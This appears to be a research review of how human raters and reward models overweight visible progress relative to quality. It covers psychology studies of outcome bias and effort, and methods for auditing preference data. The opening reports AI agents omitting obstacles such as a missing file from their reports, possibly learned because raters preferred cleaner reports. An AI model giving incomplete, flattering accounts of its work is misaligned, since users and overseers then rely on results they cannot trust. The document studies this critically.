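Agents sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models did this more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two tests, although they scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

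An agent that doesn't mention a missing file makes its report look more complete without improving the work. The omission can also do harm, because the user won't know to supply the file and may rely on a result that never used it. A rater comparing a report that mentions the missing file with one that doesn't might prefer the one that doesn't, even if both agents completed the same amount of work.

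The increase fits the theory of deceptive inflation, but it doesn't establish the cause. The models might have learned to hide obstacles because raters or automatic graders preferred cleaner reports. Or they might have learned to write shorter reports, which left out obstacles along with other details. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so the models could often report obstacles when told to, but this doesn't explain why they had left them out. To test whether raters were responsible, a developer could train two copies of a model on judgements of the same work, one using raters who saw only the final reports and the other using raters who also saw which steps had failed.

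## Psychology experiments on judging outcomes, progress and effort

Psychologists have found several habits of judgement that could lead a rater to favour the attempt that looks further along. People rate a decision more highly if it turned out well, and sometimes think better of work that took longer. Participants in these experiments judged surgeons, second-hand dictionaries and their own pain, so the results only suggest how people might rate robots and chatbots. Some studies of AI raters are relevant to the same predictions, though most were designed to answer other questions.

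### The same decision with a good or bad result

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with heart pain could have a bypass operation. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students read one version in which the operation succeeded and another, placed far from the first in the list, in which the man died. They rated the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

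The doctor faced the same odds in both versions, so the result had no bearing on how good the decision was. Yet the students showed outcome bias: across seven such pairs of cases, they rated the decision 0.70 points higher on average when it turned out well (p < 0.001).

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person read only one version and had to answer questions about the facts, including the 8% risk, before rating the decision.

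| Who chose the operation | Original, success | Original, failure | Replication, success | Replication, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.85 | −0.05 | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The effect was larger in the replication, perhaps because many of the original students remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, which nobody in the replication could do. Neither experiment included people who didn't know the result, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them.

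The two groups also differed in whether they thought the outcome should count. Of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked, seven said it shouldn't and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. In the replication, most participants thought it was right to consider the outcome. Only 44 said it shouldn't count, and they too gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96, p = 0.03). Online workers who rate AI systems may also think the outcome should count, in which case asking them to be careful would not change their ratings much.

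Outcome bias may not extend to every kind of judgement. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to confirm an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems.

### What a rater can learn from a result

A rater who prefers the robot that succeeded isn't necessarily biased. Baron and Hershey point out that a result is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. They therefore gave students all the relevant odds, but people who rate robots rarely have that information.

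Suppose a robot's control program is equally likely to have a success rate of 90% or 50%. After one success, the chance that it is the 90% program rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. After one failure, that chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 17%. A rater who wants to know which program is better should therefore take the result into account.

Judging by results can still mislead when a rare failure is very expensive. Suppose that, compared with a slow robot, a fast one saves its owner $1 of time on 92% of attempts and breaks $50 worth of plates on the other 8%. Raters who judge each pair by its outcome will prefer the fast robot 92% of the time. But the fast robot costs its owner an average of $3.08 more per attempt (0.08 × 50 − 0.92 × 1). A rater who judged how the robot carried the plates could object to the risk even when nothing broke.

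In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated people's choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. The students knew that a fair roulette wheel determined the results, so they had no hidden information to infer. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300.

| What the man chose | What happened | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
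| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |
| The $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |

The students thought less of the safe choice when they learned that the gamble would have turned out well. Comparing two robots side by side could have a similar effect, because the rater sees what happened when another robot took the risk. A robot that carries plates slowly might look overcautious next to one that hurried and didn't drop any.

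Outcome bias predicts that a rater who sees the plates arrive safely will judge the way they were carried more favourably. The closest test with raters is Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery game with random tunnels, where the rule that counts luck and the rule that ignores it matched raters' choices about equally often. One of RoboArena's evaluators marked a robot down for reaching almost the same result by chance, so at least some raters discount luck. Neither case shows how much a lucky finish changes people's judgement of how the work was done.

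### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

People may also give a quality too little weight because they have nothing to compare it with. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students how much they would pay for two used music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, those shown the new-looking dictionary would pay more on average.

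Hsee attributes this to how easily people can judge each quality by itself. People know that a torn cover is a defect, but few know whether 10,000 entries is a lot unless they can compare the dictionary with another one. Three further studies showed similar reversals.

| Choice | Easy to judge alone | Hard to judge alone | Preferred when seen alone | Preferred side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
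| Dictionaries | Condition of the cover | Number of entries | Intact cover | More entries |
| Programmers | University grades | Programs written in an unfamiliar language | Better grades | More programs |
| Televisions | Months of warranty | Score for picture clarity | Longer warranty | Clearer picture |
| CD players | Number of discs held | Technical measure of distortion | More discs | Less distortion |

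The reversal between the two conditions was statistically significant in all four studies, although in several cases the preference within one condition was not. The study of CD players also supports the explanation, because the reversal disappeared when Hsee told students the best and worst distortion figures on the market. Those students preferred the player with less distortion even when they saw it by itself.

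The usual prediction for AI raters is that side-by-side comparison reduces progress bias, and for some aspects of execution it should. A rater who sees a single robot place a cup in 40 seconds can easily judge its progress, because the instruction specifies the goal, but may not know whether 40 seconds is slow. Seeing a second robot take 20 seconds makes the difference in speed obvious. The same applies to smoothness and the directness of the path.

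The prediction can reverse when damage is visible. A broken cup, like a torn cover, looks bad even without a comparison, while progress may be harder to judge if the task has no obvious finishing point, such as tidying a messy room. A rater who sees only one robot, which tidies 12 objects and breaks a cup, may think mainly about the cup. The 12 objects become more impressive when the rater also sees a robot that tidied six and broke nothing. The number of sources in a chatbot's answer could gain weight in the same way, because people may not know whether eight is a lot until they see an answer with three.

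Hsee (1998) reports an even closer parallel. When people saw only one set of dinnerware, they valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets, they valued the larger one more. But a buyer can throw the broken pieces away and still have more dishes, whereas a robot that breaks a cup destroys something its owner had. Preferring the larger set is therefore easier to defend than preferring a robot that tidied more but broke a cup.

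*"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (Vonasch, Hung and colleagues, 2023) repeated three of the 1998 studies with 403 people. In all three, people shown only the smaller option valued it more than people shown only the larger one valued theirs, by 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. The preference for the larger option in side-by-side comparisons was weaker, at 0.33 standard deviations in one study and 0.09, not clearly different from zero, in another. *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about the replication, suggests that Hsee's explanation may therefore be wrong.

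None of the robot studies described earlier asked for judgements of execution both singly and side by side, so the prediction still rests on an analogy. The written reasons from RoboArena fit part of the prediction, because evaluators comparing two robots often mentioned speed and decisiveness, which are hard to judge from a single attempt. Lyu and colleagues' charts, which show when a path is unusually long for the dataset, give the kind of information that removed the reversal for CD players.

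### When comparison makes outcomes count for more

In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that side-by-side comparison increased outcome bias, though they had expected it to decrease. Participants judged a person whose fair intentions led to a bad result, a person whose selfish intentions led to a good one, or both together. Those who judged both gave more weight to the results. In another experiment, people who compared two investment managers showed more outcome bias when allocating money than people who judged one at a time.

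Drawing people's attention to intentions before revealing the results helped them overcome the bias. A robot may have no intentions to judge, but a rater could similarly assess how it handles an object before seeing whether the task succeeds. Raters might then be less likely to excuse careless handling because the task succeeded.

Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper on Sezer's experiments, but her three co-authors state that she was not involved in collecting the data. Their statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website that documents who collected the data for papers Gino co-wrote. Researchers set up the website after allegations of data tampering in some of her other papers.

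Comparison sometimes draws attention to the right thing. Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016), in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias. Joint Versus Separate Evaluation*, found that evaluators relied more on individual performance when they compared candidates, and more on group stereotypes when they judged one candidate alone. The evaluators needed to predict performance, so in this case comparison improved their judgement.

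Seeing two outcomes side by side can also make a difference in quantity seem more important than it is. In *Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004), people who considered two outcomes together overestimated how much happier an author would be after selling 160 copies of a book instead of 80. A later replication confirmed this result, although its overall findings were mixed. A rater who watches one robot complete 80% of a task and another complete 90% might give the extra ten points more weight than the robots' owner would.

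Comparison could therefore increase or reduce progress bias, depending on which quality is hard to judge without a comparison and how the display presents the result. A developer can't assume that replacing single ratings with pairwise comparisons will correct the bias.

### How quickly things improve

Raters may care how quickly a robot is approaching its goal as well as how close it is. *Velocity Relation* (Hsee and Abelson, 1991) distinguishes three influences on satisfaction: the current level of an outcome (position), how far it has moved from a reference level (displacement), and how fast it is changing (velocity). People were more satisfied when an outcome improved faster, both in a questionnaire and in an experiment where outcomes changed on a computer screen.

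People also like improvement to accelerate. Tu and Hsee (2018), in *Hedonomics*, describe video game research in which players were happier with a score that rose by larger and larger amounts (10, 20, 40, 80) than with one that rose steadily (100, 200, 300, 400), even when the score earned them nothing.

Suppose two robots both clear 80% of a table in a minute. One clears 70% in the first half-minute and 10% in the second, while the other clears 20% and then 60%. If raters respond to velocity, they should prefer the second robot, because it is clearing the table faster at the end. This preference might be reasonable if the clip ends while both robots are still working, since the second seems more likely to finish soon. It would be harder to justify if both robots had stopped for good.

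The weights that the delivery players' choices gave to the values of the starting and end positions offer a partial test, because they can be rewritten in Hsee and Abelson's terms:

−0.53 × V(start) + 0.94 × V(end) = 0.53 × (V(end) − V(start)) + 0.41 × V(end)

The players' choices depended on both displacement (weight 0.53) and position (weight 0.41). If they had followed regret exactly, the weights would have been 1 and 0. Velocity remains untested because most clips were three moves long, so a van that gained more also gained it faster.

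The wording of the question might also matter. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* reports a questionnaire study in which velocity affected satisfaction more when the outcome was framed as a change than as an overall position. Asking "Which robot made more progress?" may therefore favour fast improvement more than asking "Which robot left the table in a better state?" But the participants were judging their satisfaction with outcomes, and people may not feel the same way about someone else's robot.

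### Worst moments and endings

*Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) studied 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having a treatment that breaks up kidney stones. Patients rated their pain every minute and later rated how bad the whole procedure had been. The later ratings depended strongly on the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes, but hardly at all on how long the procedure lasted.

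If raters remember a robot's work in the same way, a late error should lower their ratings more than an equally serious early one. Suppose two robots each perform five steps, and each step is scored from 0 to 10 for quality. The first robot scores 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, and the second scores 8, 8, 8, 8 and 2, so both average 6.8. A rater who averaged the worst and last steps would give the first robot (2 + 8) / 2 = 5 and the second (2 + 2) / 2 = 2.

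This habit would often look like progress bias. An attempt that reaches its goal usually ends well, so a rater could forget an early collision, while an attempt that stops halfway ends with its failure. The two would differ if a robot stacked nine plates and knocked them all over with the tenth. A rater who concentrates on the ending should rate that attempt very low, but RoboArena's progress score would still reflect the furthest point the robot reached.

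If raters have the same habit, one bad collision will count for more than several small bumps, even if the bumps do more damage in total. They might also fail to distinguish a robot that scraped the table for two seconds from one that scraped it for twenty.

Yu and colleagues' tea-making experiment seems to support the prediction about endings, because the robot that lost its cup at the start still ended with a high rating. But people gave ratings throughout the video, so they may have been judging only the robot's latest movements, whereas patients in the hospital study looked back on the whole procedure. A proper test would ask raters for a single rating of the whole attempt, with the same collision early in some videos and late in others.

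Giving a late error more weight can also be reasonable. A robot that drops a cup early may have time to pick it up, but one that drops it at the end leaves the owner to deal with it. A test of whether memory is responsible would need the early and late collisions to cause the same damage and leave the same final scene. Raters can also replay a video, which should make an early error easier to remember than early pain.

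### Effort as a sign of quality

In *The effort heuristic* (2004), Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt tested whether people use effort to judge quality. In the first of three experiments, according to the online magazine Big Think, they told some participants that a poem had taken 4 hours to write and others that it had taken 18. Those told 18 hours rated the poem more highly and thought it was worth more money. The other two experiments used paintings and medieval arms and armour.

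*"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited* (Ziano, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the finding for paintings but not for the poem. A revised attempt with the poem gave mixed results.

People's beliefs about what produces good work may explain some of the inconsistency. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) exposed participants to the idea that good art takes effort or the idea that it takes talent. Whether participants inferred quality from effort depended on which idea was on their minds. The order of the questions also mattered, so a short survey about an agent's skill could change how raters interpret a long running time.

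If preference labels follow the same pattern, signs of hard work will raise ratings even when the work is no better. A data-analysis agent might gain votes by running for 20 minutes or producing extra files. In DSArena, the analysis that ran longer usually won, which fits this prediction, but the votes don't show whether users noticed the running time. Researchers could test the prediction by giving raters identical reports with different stated running times, as Kruger and colleagues did with the poem.

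Raters seem less likely to admire effort in robots. RoboArena's evaluators praised quick work and success on the first try, and RoboGrade's reviewer ranked successful attempts lower when they included more retries. If these raters admired effort, they might have excused retries or even credited the robot for persistence. People may see a retry as evidence that the robot lacks skill, much as someone who thinks good art takes talent may be unimpressed by a painter who needed weeks to finish a picture.

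### People pursuing their own goals

Two well-known findings about progress are easy to misapply to raters. In *The Goal-Gradient Hypothesis Resurrected* (2006), Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng found that customers with a loyalty card that earned them a free coffee after ten purchases bought coffee more often as they got closer to the reward.

Nunes and Drèze (2006), in *The Endowed Progress Effect*, gave out 300 loyalty cards at a car wash. Half the cards needed eight stamps for a free wash. The other half needed ten but already had two, so every customer had to buy eight washes. Customers completed 34% of the cards that came with two stamps and 19% of the others.

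These experiments measured how hard people worked to earn a reward for themselves, so they don't show that someone watching a robot will overlook a scratch because the robot has almost finished. *Moving Beyond Discrepancies* (2009) found that the speed of progress affects satisfaction and motivation, but it also concerns people pursuing their own goals.

The delivery players somewhat favored vans that started nearer the destination, which resembles the effect of the two free stamps. But the customers changed how much they bought, while the players only chose between clips. Extra motivation isn't needed to explain the players' preference, since vans nearer their destination really are closer to earning $50.

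The findings could be more relevant when the rater has a stake in the task. Someone who has waited 12 minutes for an agent to analyse their own data may be eager for a finished report, and so more willing to excuse a weak test in it. A paid contractor comparing the same two reports would have less reason to hurry. If goal-gradient effects influence preference labels, users judging their own tasks should prefer finished-looking work more strongly than contractors judging the same outputs. DSArena can't show whether they do, because it collected votes only from users judging their own tasks.

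## Testing a preference dataset for the bias

Among the studies described so far, only work on the delivery game both set a standard for weighing progress against quality and measured how raters weighed them. Anyone checking a preference dataset for the bias can do both with a few hundred well-chosen comparisons. RoboArena's public labels could supply some of the material, but other people would have to rescore the attempts, because the same evaluators gave both the preferences and the progress scores.

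### Setting the standard and scoring the attempts

The auditor first asks the task owner how much quality a given amount of progress is worth. Few owners could name a ratio, but many could say what quality score a robot that clears 60% of a table would need to be as good as one that clears 80% with a quality of 0.6. An owner who answers 0.8 gives progress and quality equal weight, and one who answers 1 gives progress twice the weight of quality.

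Before looking at any labels, the auditor should write down this ratio, the two scales, and any faults that disqualify an attempt. Someone who has already seen the labels could unintentionally choose a ratio that makes the raters look biased or unbiased.

People who did not give the preferences then score each attempt, ideally with one group scoring progress and another scoring quality. In a simulator, some of these scores can come from physical records instead. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), for example, calculates separate scores for progress, manipulation quality, safety and stability from object positions, contacts and the robot's movements.

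AI models are cheaper scorers, but they are much better at judging progress than damage. Navasardyan and colleagues tested eleven of them on RoboGrade using balanced accuracy, which weights each category equally so that a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 89.7% for task completion but only 57.1% for severity of harm. It recognised more than 93% of the harmless attempts but 34.1% of those with severe harm, so an audit that relied on it would treat many damaging attempts as clean.

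### Matched pairs

The auditor uses the scores to build three kinds of matched pairs. In these examples, the first number is the progress score and the second is the quality score.

| Kind of pair | Attempt A | Attempt B | What the choices show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal progress | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.9 | Whether raters respond to quality |
| Equal quality | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6 | Whether raters respond to progress |
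| Conflict | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.8 | How raters trade one for the other |

Only the conflict pairs test the trade-off directly. Suppose a rater always chooses the robot that got further and uses quality only to break ties. In the equal-progress pairs, this rater picks the careful robot every time and seems to care a great deal about quality. But in the conflict pairs, the same rater picks the robot that got further, even if it was only slightly ahead and the other worked far more carefully.

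The most useful conflict pairs are those whose two options the owner would consider equally good. If the owner weights progress and quality equally, the conflict pair in the table is one of these. Raters who share the owner's ratio should then split 50–50, whether they are consistent or erratic, because the weighted sum is zero at any scale. For other pairs, the expected split also depends on how consistent the raters are.

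A random sample of recordings may not contain enough conflict pairs, because serious faults may be rare, as they are in RoboGrade. The auditor may have to search a large collection for suitable attempts or stage some, for example by having a robot drop a cup and then finish the job.

### How many comparisons the audit needs

Suppose the auditor wants to detect a 60–40 split in favour of the robot that got further. For the pair in the table, this would mean that raters had a progress weight of about 3.35 if their quality weight were 2. The usual formula, which *artbin*, a paper on sample sizes for clinical trials, gives in general form, is

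n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real 60–40 split. The standard deviation of a single vote is 0.5 under a 50–50 split and √(0.6 × 0.4) under a 60–40 split, and 0.1 is the gap between 60% and 50%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler formula that uses 0.5 for both standard deviations and yields about 196.

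The number of comparisons needed rises quickly as the bias gets smaller. A 70–30 split takes 47 comparisons to detect, while a 55–45 split takes about 780. Ties don't count towards the total, so if raters call a quarter of the pairs ties, the auditor needs 259 pairs to get 194 choices.

The formula also assumes that every vote is independent. Votes from one rater tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information. If each rater gives m votes and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same rater, the auditor has to multiply the total by the design effect:

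1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the audit needs 379 votes from about 19 people. Collecting more votes from fewer people may not be enough. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.1 can never supply more information than 100 independent votes, however many votes they cast.

Raters who share an employer or training may also judge alike. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates that one vote each from 1,000 raters would be worth only 48 independent votes if the raters worked in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who label preference data, so the auditor would have to estimate it from a pilot. Correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change its average, and a bias that all the raters share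 stays in the data however many of them vote.

### Fitting the two weights

The auditor can use the three kinds of pairs together to estimate the weights in the two-weight model. A logistic regression predicts each choice from the differences in progress and quality, and its two coefficients are the weights. The regression should also include a term for whether an attempt appeared on the left or right, in case raters favour one side.

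Suppose raters choose the better-executed attempt 73% of the time in equal-progress pairs where quality differs by 0.5. The log-odds of 73% is about 1, so the quality weight is 1 / 0.5 = 2. If they choose the attempt that got further 88% of the time in equal-quality pairs where progress differs by 0.5, the log-odds is about 2 and the progress weight is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The raters therefore give progress twice the weight of quality, while the owner weights them equally.

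These weights predict that raters will choose the robot that got further in 65% of conflict pairs like the one in the table. If raters choose it 80% of the time, the model doesn't fully capture how they choose, perhaps because some use quality only to break ties. The auditor should then rely on the conflict pairs rather than the fitted ratio.

A ratio is also unstable when the quality weight is close to zero, since a small change in that weight can turn 10 to 1 into 50 to 1. A safer test is whether the progress weight differs from the owner's ratio times the quality weight. To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor can repeatedly resample whole raters rather than single votes, which accounts for the similarity among each person's answers.

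### Why noisy quality scores make raters look biased

Measurement error is the biggest danger in such an audit. Suppose raters give progress and quality a weight of 2 each, exactly as the owner wants. The progress scores are accurate, but half of the variation in the measured quality differences is scoring error (a reliability of 0.5). If progress and quality are uncorrelated, the fitted quality weight will be about 1, while the progress weight will stay near 2. The raters will seem to give progress twice the weight of quality, although they have no bias.

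The weight shrinks because noisy scores exaggerate differences. When one robot scores 0.4 lower than another on quality, it is on average only 0.2 worse. Raters respond to the 0.2 difference, but the regression divides their response by 0.4. In a linear model, the fitted weight equals the true weight multiplied by the reliability. Nab and Groenwold (2021) explain in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* that this is only approximately true in a logistic model, and only when the effect is moderate or the error small.

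The distortion changes if progress and quality are correlated. The table shows approximate results for the same raters and reliability, assuming the true differences in progress and quality vary by the same amount.

| Correlation between progress and quality | Fitted progress weight | Fitted quality weight | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 to 1 |
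| 0.5 | 2.57 | 0.86 | 3 to 1 |

When progress and quality are positively correlated, as they may be in ordinary recordings, the estimated effect of progress includes some of the effect of quality that the scores failed to measure. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, both of which hot weather causes. Ice cream sales still seemed to predict deaths in 92% of simulations that controlled for people's rough ratings of the heat instead of the temperature. Larger samples make such false findings more likely because they reduce the random error in the estimate but not its bias, so collecting more votes would make the audit more likely to report a false effect of progress.

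Errors in the quality scores affect the conflict pairs too. If an auditor picks pairs whose quality scores differ by 0.3, the true difference will average only about 0.15 when the scores' reliability is 0.5. Unbiased raters would then choose the robot that got further 57% of the time, and with about 350 votes the audit would have an 80% chance of reporting a bias that doesn't exist. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the pairs with one set of scores and measuring the differences with a fresh set.

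Quality scores probably contain more noise than progress scores, because people agree less about them, as in the tea-making experiment. Matching also makes the difference between the two quality scores in a pair less reliable. If single quality scores have a reliability of 0.8 and the scores of the two attempts in each pair have a correlation of 0.6, the reliability of the difference is only (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

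### Scoring quality more than once

Repeated scoring reduces the noise and shows how large it is. If a single score of the quality difference has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four independent scores has a reliability of 0.8. *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure* recommends using different observers who can't see each other's results, because someone who repeats a measurement may remember the first answer.

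The auditor can then correct for the remaining error with regression calibration, which in its simplest form divides the fitted weight by the reliability. A quality weight of 1 with a reliability of 0.5 becomes 2. Nab and Groenwold applied the method to the link between blood pressure and a marker of kidney function in pregnant women. Using four readings per woman, they estimated the reliability of a single reading at 0.6. The correction raised the estimated effect from 1.18 to 2.04, but it also raised the upper end of the confidence interval from 2.23 to 4.23. An audit that corrects for noise therefore needs more votes to reach the same precision.

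Scoring every pair several times is expensive, so the auditor may re-score only some of them. *Reflection on modern methods* warns that too small a subsample makes the correction imprecise. The division is also only approximate in a logistic model, and it can overcorrect, according to *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026).

None of this removes errors that scorers share, such as a collision that all four miss. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that the assertiveness of a chatbot's answer affected how people labelled its errors, so the same features can mislead both the raters and the separate scorers. Contact sensors, program tests and other physical or factual checks protect against shared errors better than adding another scorer does.

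### Cutting the clip and hiding the outcome

Two experiments can test whether visible progress itself changes people's judgements. Raters in both groups watch the same robot do the same work, so neither experiment requires a perfect quality score.

For the first, the auditor takes a recording and cuts it just before or just after a milestone, such as the robot releasing a cup onto a shelf. Each rater compares one version, chosen at random, with the same rival attempt. Suppose the milestone adds 0.2 to progress and the owner's progress weight is 2. If half the raters prefer the shorter version to the rival, about 60% should prefer the longer version to the rival. If 70% do, the raters' choices imply a progress weight of about 4.2.

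The extra footage in the longer version could also affect choices, even if nothing important happens in it. The auditor therefore needs a control cut that adds the same number of seconds without reaching a milestone. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a similar baseline in tests of language models, comparing the effect of a meaningful prompt change with that of a harmless paraphrase.

Raters can also answer a separate question about how carefully the robot handled the cup before the cut. That part of the video is identical in both versions, so the answers should not depend on whether the cup reaches the shelf. If raters score the handling higher when it does, the robot's success is affecting how they judge the earlier handling.

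The second experiment tests this outcome effect more directly. One group judges the handling before learning whether the cup stayed on the shelf, and other groups judge it after seeing the cup stay or fall. A simulator can produce both endings from the same starting point. The group that doesn't know the outcome is the baseline that the experiments on the heart operation lacked. Each rater should judge only once, because people who have already given a rating may stick to it. The auditor should also tell all the groups how often the robot succeeds, so that a single result tells them little more about its skill.

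Comparing two groups takes more votes than comparing one group with a fixed 50%. Distinguishing 50% from 60% requires 388 independent votes in each group, according to the formula for two proportions in *Statistical primer*.

### Testing the reward model

A reward model can weigh progress and quality differently from the people whose choices trained it, so the audit should test both. The auditor has the model score pairs held out of its training, then regresses the difference between the two scores in each pair on the differences in progress and quality. If the ratio of the weight on progress to the weight on quality is 1 to 1 for the raters and 6 to 1 for the model, the extra weight on progress came from the training rather than the raters.

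Conflict pairs on which the owner is indifferent are less useful here, because a reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time. The auditor should add pairs where the owner would clearly choose the careful attempt and count how often the model scores the other one higher. *Grana* (2026) provides a test for equal-progress pairs. Annotators mark moments of good and bad execution within the same step of a task, and the test measures how often a model scores the good moment higher. Random scoring would get 50%. The published version uses only 12 bad moments per task, so its results could easily change with a few more.

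*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how models and people judge chatbot answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, and people judged 100 of the resulting pairs for each feature. This showed where reward models favoured the rewritten answer more than the human majority did.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test for robots. Its benchmark contains 1,117 videos of real robots, including some that wipe a table with an empty gripper or put an object in the wrong place. The paper measures how often a failed attempt of this kind scored at least as high as a typical completed one. This was rare for Robometer and GPT-6.1 Sol, but TOPReward scored half or more of the failures that high.

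Wrong placements were especially difficult for models that track progress from moment to moment. On videos where a robot broke part of the instruction, most of the 27 evaluators tested did worse than a rule that always predicts rising progress. Dropping an object looks like a setback, but a robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf moves just as it would when putting it on the right one. These videos test whether a model scores apparent progress as real progress. They don't include a trade-off between real progress and careful work, so an auditor would still need conflict pairs like those described above.

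### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient summarises how well a reward function agrees with a person's ordering of attempts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, defined it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward function's ordering, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

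In their example, a reward function gives a safe drive 10 points, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who crashes one time in ten and otherwise arrives safely averages 4 points, so the reward function ranks this driver above the parked car. Most people would prefer the parked car. The four options form six pairs, of which five are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

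The coefficient doesn't require anyone to know the true reward, and it can help people design a reward function. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 specialists set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. Six of them saw the coefficient, and policies trained with their rewards landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five (p = 0.042).

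Predictions of later preferences can be unreliable when they are based on few comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), predictions were clearly better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, and those comparisons came from an AI model rather than people.

The coefficient also treats the person's ordering as correct, which is a more serious problem for an audit. Suppose progress and quality conflict in 10 of a dataset's 100 pairs. In those 10, the owner would choose the careful attempt, but the raters choose the one that got further. A reward function that ignores quality agrees with the raters on every pair and gets a coefficient of 1, while one that follows the owner's wishes gets (90 − 10) / 100 = 0.8, so the worse reward function scores higher. The 2025 paper warns that the measure may mislead designers if people's stated preferences don't reflect what they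 believe.

The 2026 paper also turns the coefficient into a training objective and proves that, under idealised conditions, mislabelled pairs don't change which reward function is best. The proof assumes that each pair's label is wrong less than half the time. Random mistakes usually meet this condition, but a shared bias may not. In the earlier example, raters with weights of 6 and 1 went against the owner's wishes 62% of the time.

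A single coefficient also doesn't identify which part of a reward function is wrong, and the 2026 paper leaves that to future work. An auditor can partly locate the error by replacing the raters' ordering with the owner's and calculating the coefficient for the conflict pairs alone. The reward function that ignores quality would score 0.8 against the owner's ordering over all 100 pairs, but −1 on the 10 conflict pairs.

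## Correcting learned rewards

Suppose an audit shows that a reward model gives progress six times the weight of quality, when the owner wants them to count equally. The developer has to remove the excess weight without removing progress from the reward entirely, because the owner still wants the table cleared.

### Separate scores with a cap

A developer can score each aspect of an attempt separately and combine the scores by a stated rule. *Trusting Imagined Futures* does this for very short stretches of simulated robot work, each lasting less than half a second. It gives each stretch a score from 0 to 1 for progress (P), goal correctness (G), manipulation quality (M), execution stability (E) and safety (S). Goal correctness depends on whether the robot is handling the right object and moving it to the right place. The total is

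(0.35P + 0.30G + 0.20M + 0.15E) × (0.35 + 0.65S)

The rule then applies two caps. If safety is below 0.34, the total can't exceed 0.339. If progress and goal correctness are both below 0.67, the total can't exceed 0.666, so graceful handling can't make up for a job that is far from done.

Suppose robot A puts a plate in the rack but knocks a glass off the counter. It scores 1 for progress and goal correctness, 0.8 for manipulation and stability, and 0.3 for safety. Robot B works safely but gets less than halfway. It scores 0.4 for progress, 0.5 for goal correctness, 0.6 for manipulation and stability, and 0.9 for safety.

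| Stage of the calculation | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| After multiplying by the safety factor | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| After the caps | 0.34 | 0.47 |

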